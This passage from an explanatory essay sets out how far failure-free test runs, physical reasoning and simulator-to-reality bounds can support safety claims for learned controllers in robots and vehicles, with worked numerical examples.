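Untested conditions also limit what the team can say about driving overall. Suppose black ice makes up 2% of driving, and 3,000 runs without black ice produce no failures, which bounds the failure rate in those conditions at 0.1%. Since the controller could fail every time on black ice, the overall bound is $0.98 \times 0.1\% + 2\%$, or about 2.1%. More runs without black ice can't bring it below 2%.

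GS and colleagues report an example from a simulated task in which a robot had to reach a goal without spending too long in hazardous areas. One policy failed in 2.9% of 10,000 undisturbed runs, with an upper bound of 3.3%, so it passed the 5% limit. It failed in 68% of runs when random noise was added to both its sensors and its commands. The policy had also passed all nine settings of a test labelled adversarial, with failure rates of about 3%, so even a test designed to be hard did not reveal the problem.

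### What physical knowledge has to show

Engineers can fairly reply that they never start from test results alone. They don't test a bridge under every possible load, because they can use mechanics to predict how steel behaves between the loads they have tested. Similarly, physics can rule out many versions of world B. If a car can stop within a given distance on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.1, it can also do so at 0.4 with the same braking command. Evidence from similar vehicles can make other versions very unlikely.

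This reply is correct, and without it no safety claim about new conditions would be justified. But the link has to hold for the whole system, including the learned part. Mechanics gives the braking distance once the car brakes, but the network may not brake when wet leaves make the road look unlike anything in its training images. Even a cautious assumption can be unsafe in a control loop, as it was when the racing filter assumed too little grip.

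The link must also be quantitative. Tangri and Calliess prove that the real cost of a policy is at most its simulated cost plus a gap. If a policy can incur a cost of up to 1 per step and each step counts 1% less than the one before, the highest possible total is 100. If the simulator and reality start alike and differ by a total variation distance of only 0.001 in how the state changes at each step, the gap is 9.9. At 0.01 per step, the gap is 99, and the bound rules out almost no real cost. Tangri and Calliess use this result only to estimate how much real data their test will need, so their guarantee does not depend on the simulator.

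Claims about very rare failures have to rest mostly on physical arguments and earlier evidence. A thousand hours of testing without a failure support a claim of at most about one failure in 330 hours. If a manufacturer claims one failure in a billion hours on that record, its physical argument and earlier evidence must justify the remaining factor of three million, so they need at least as much scrutiny as the tests.

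Engineers can test the link by using it to predict the failure rate in a new condition before running the controller there. Each condition counts as one trial, however many runs it contains. If the predictions are correct in 20 conditions chosen at random from a larger set, the link could still be wrong in up to 13.9% of that set.
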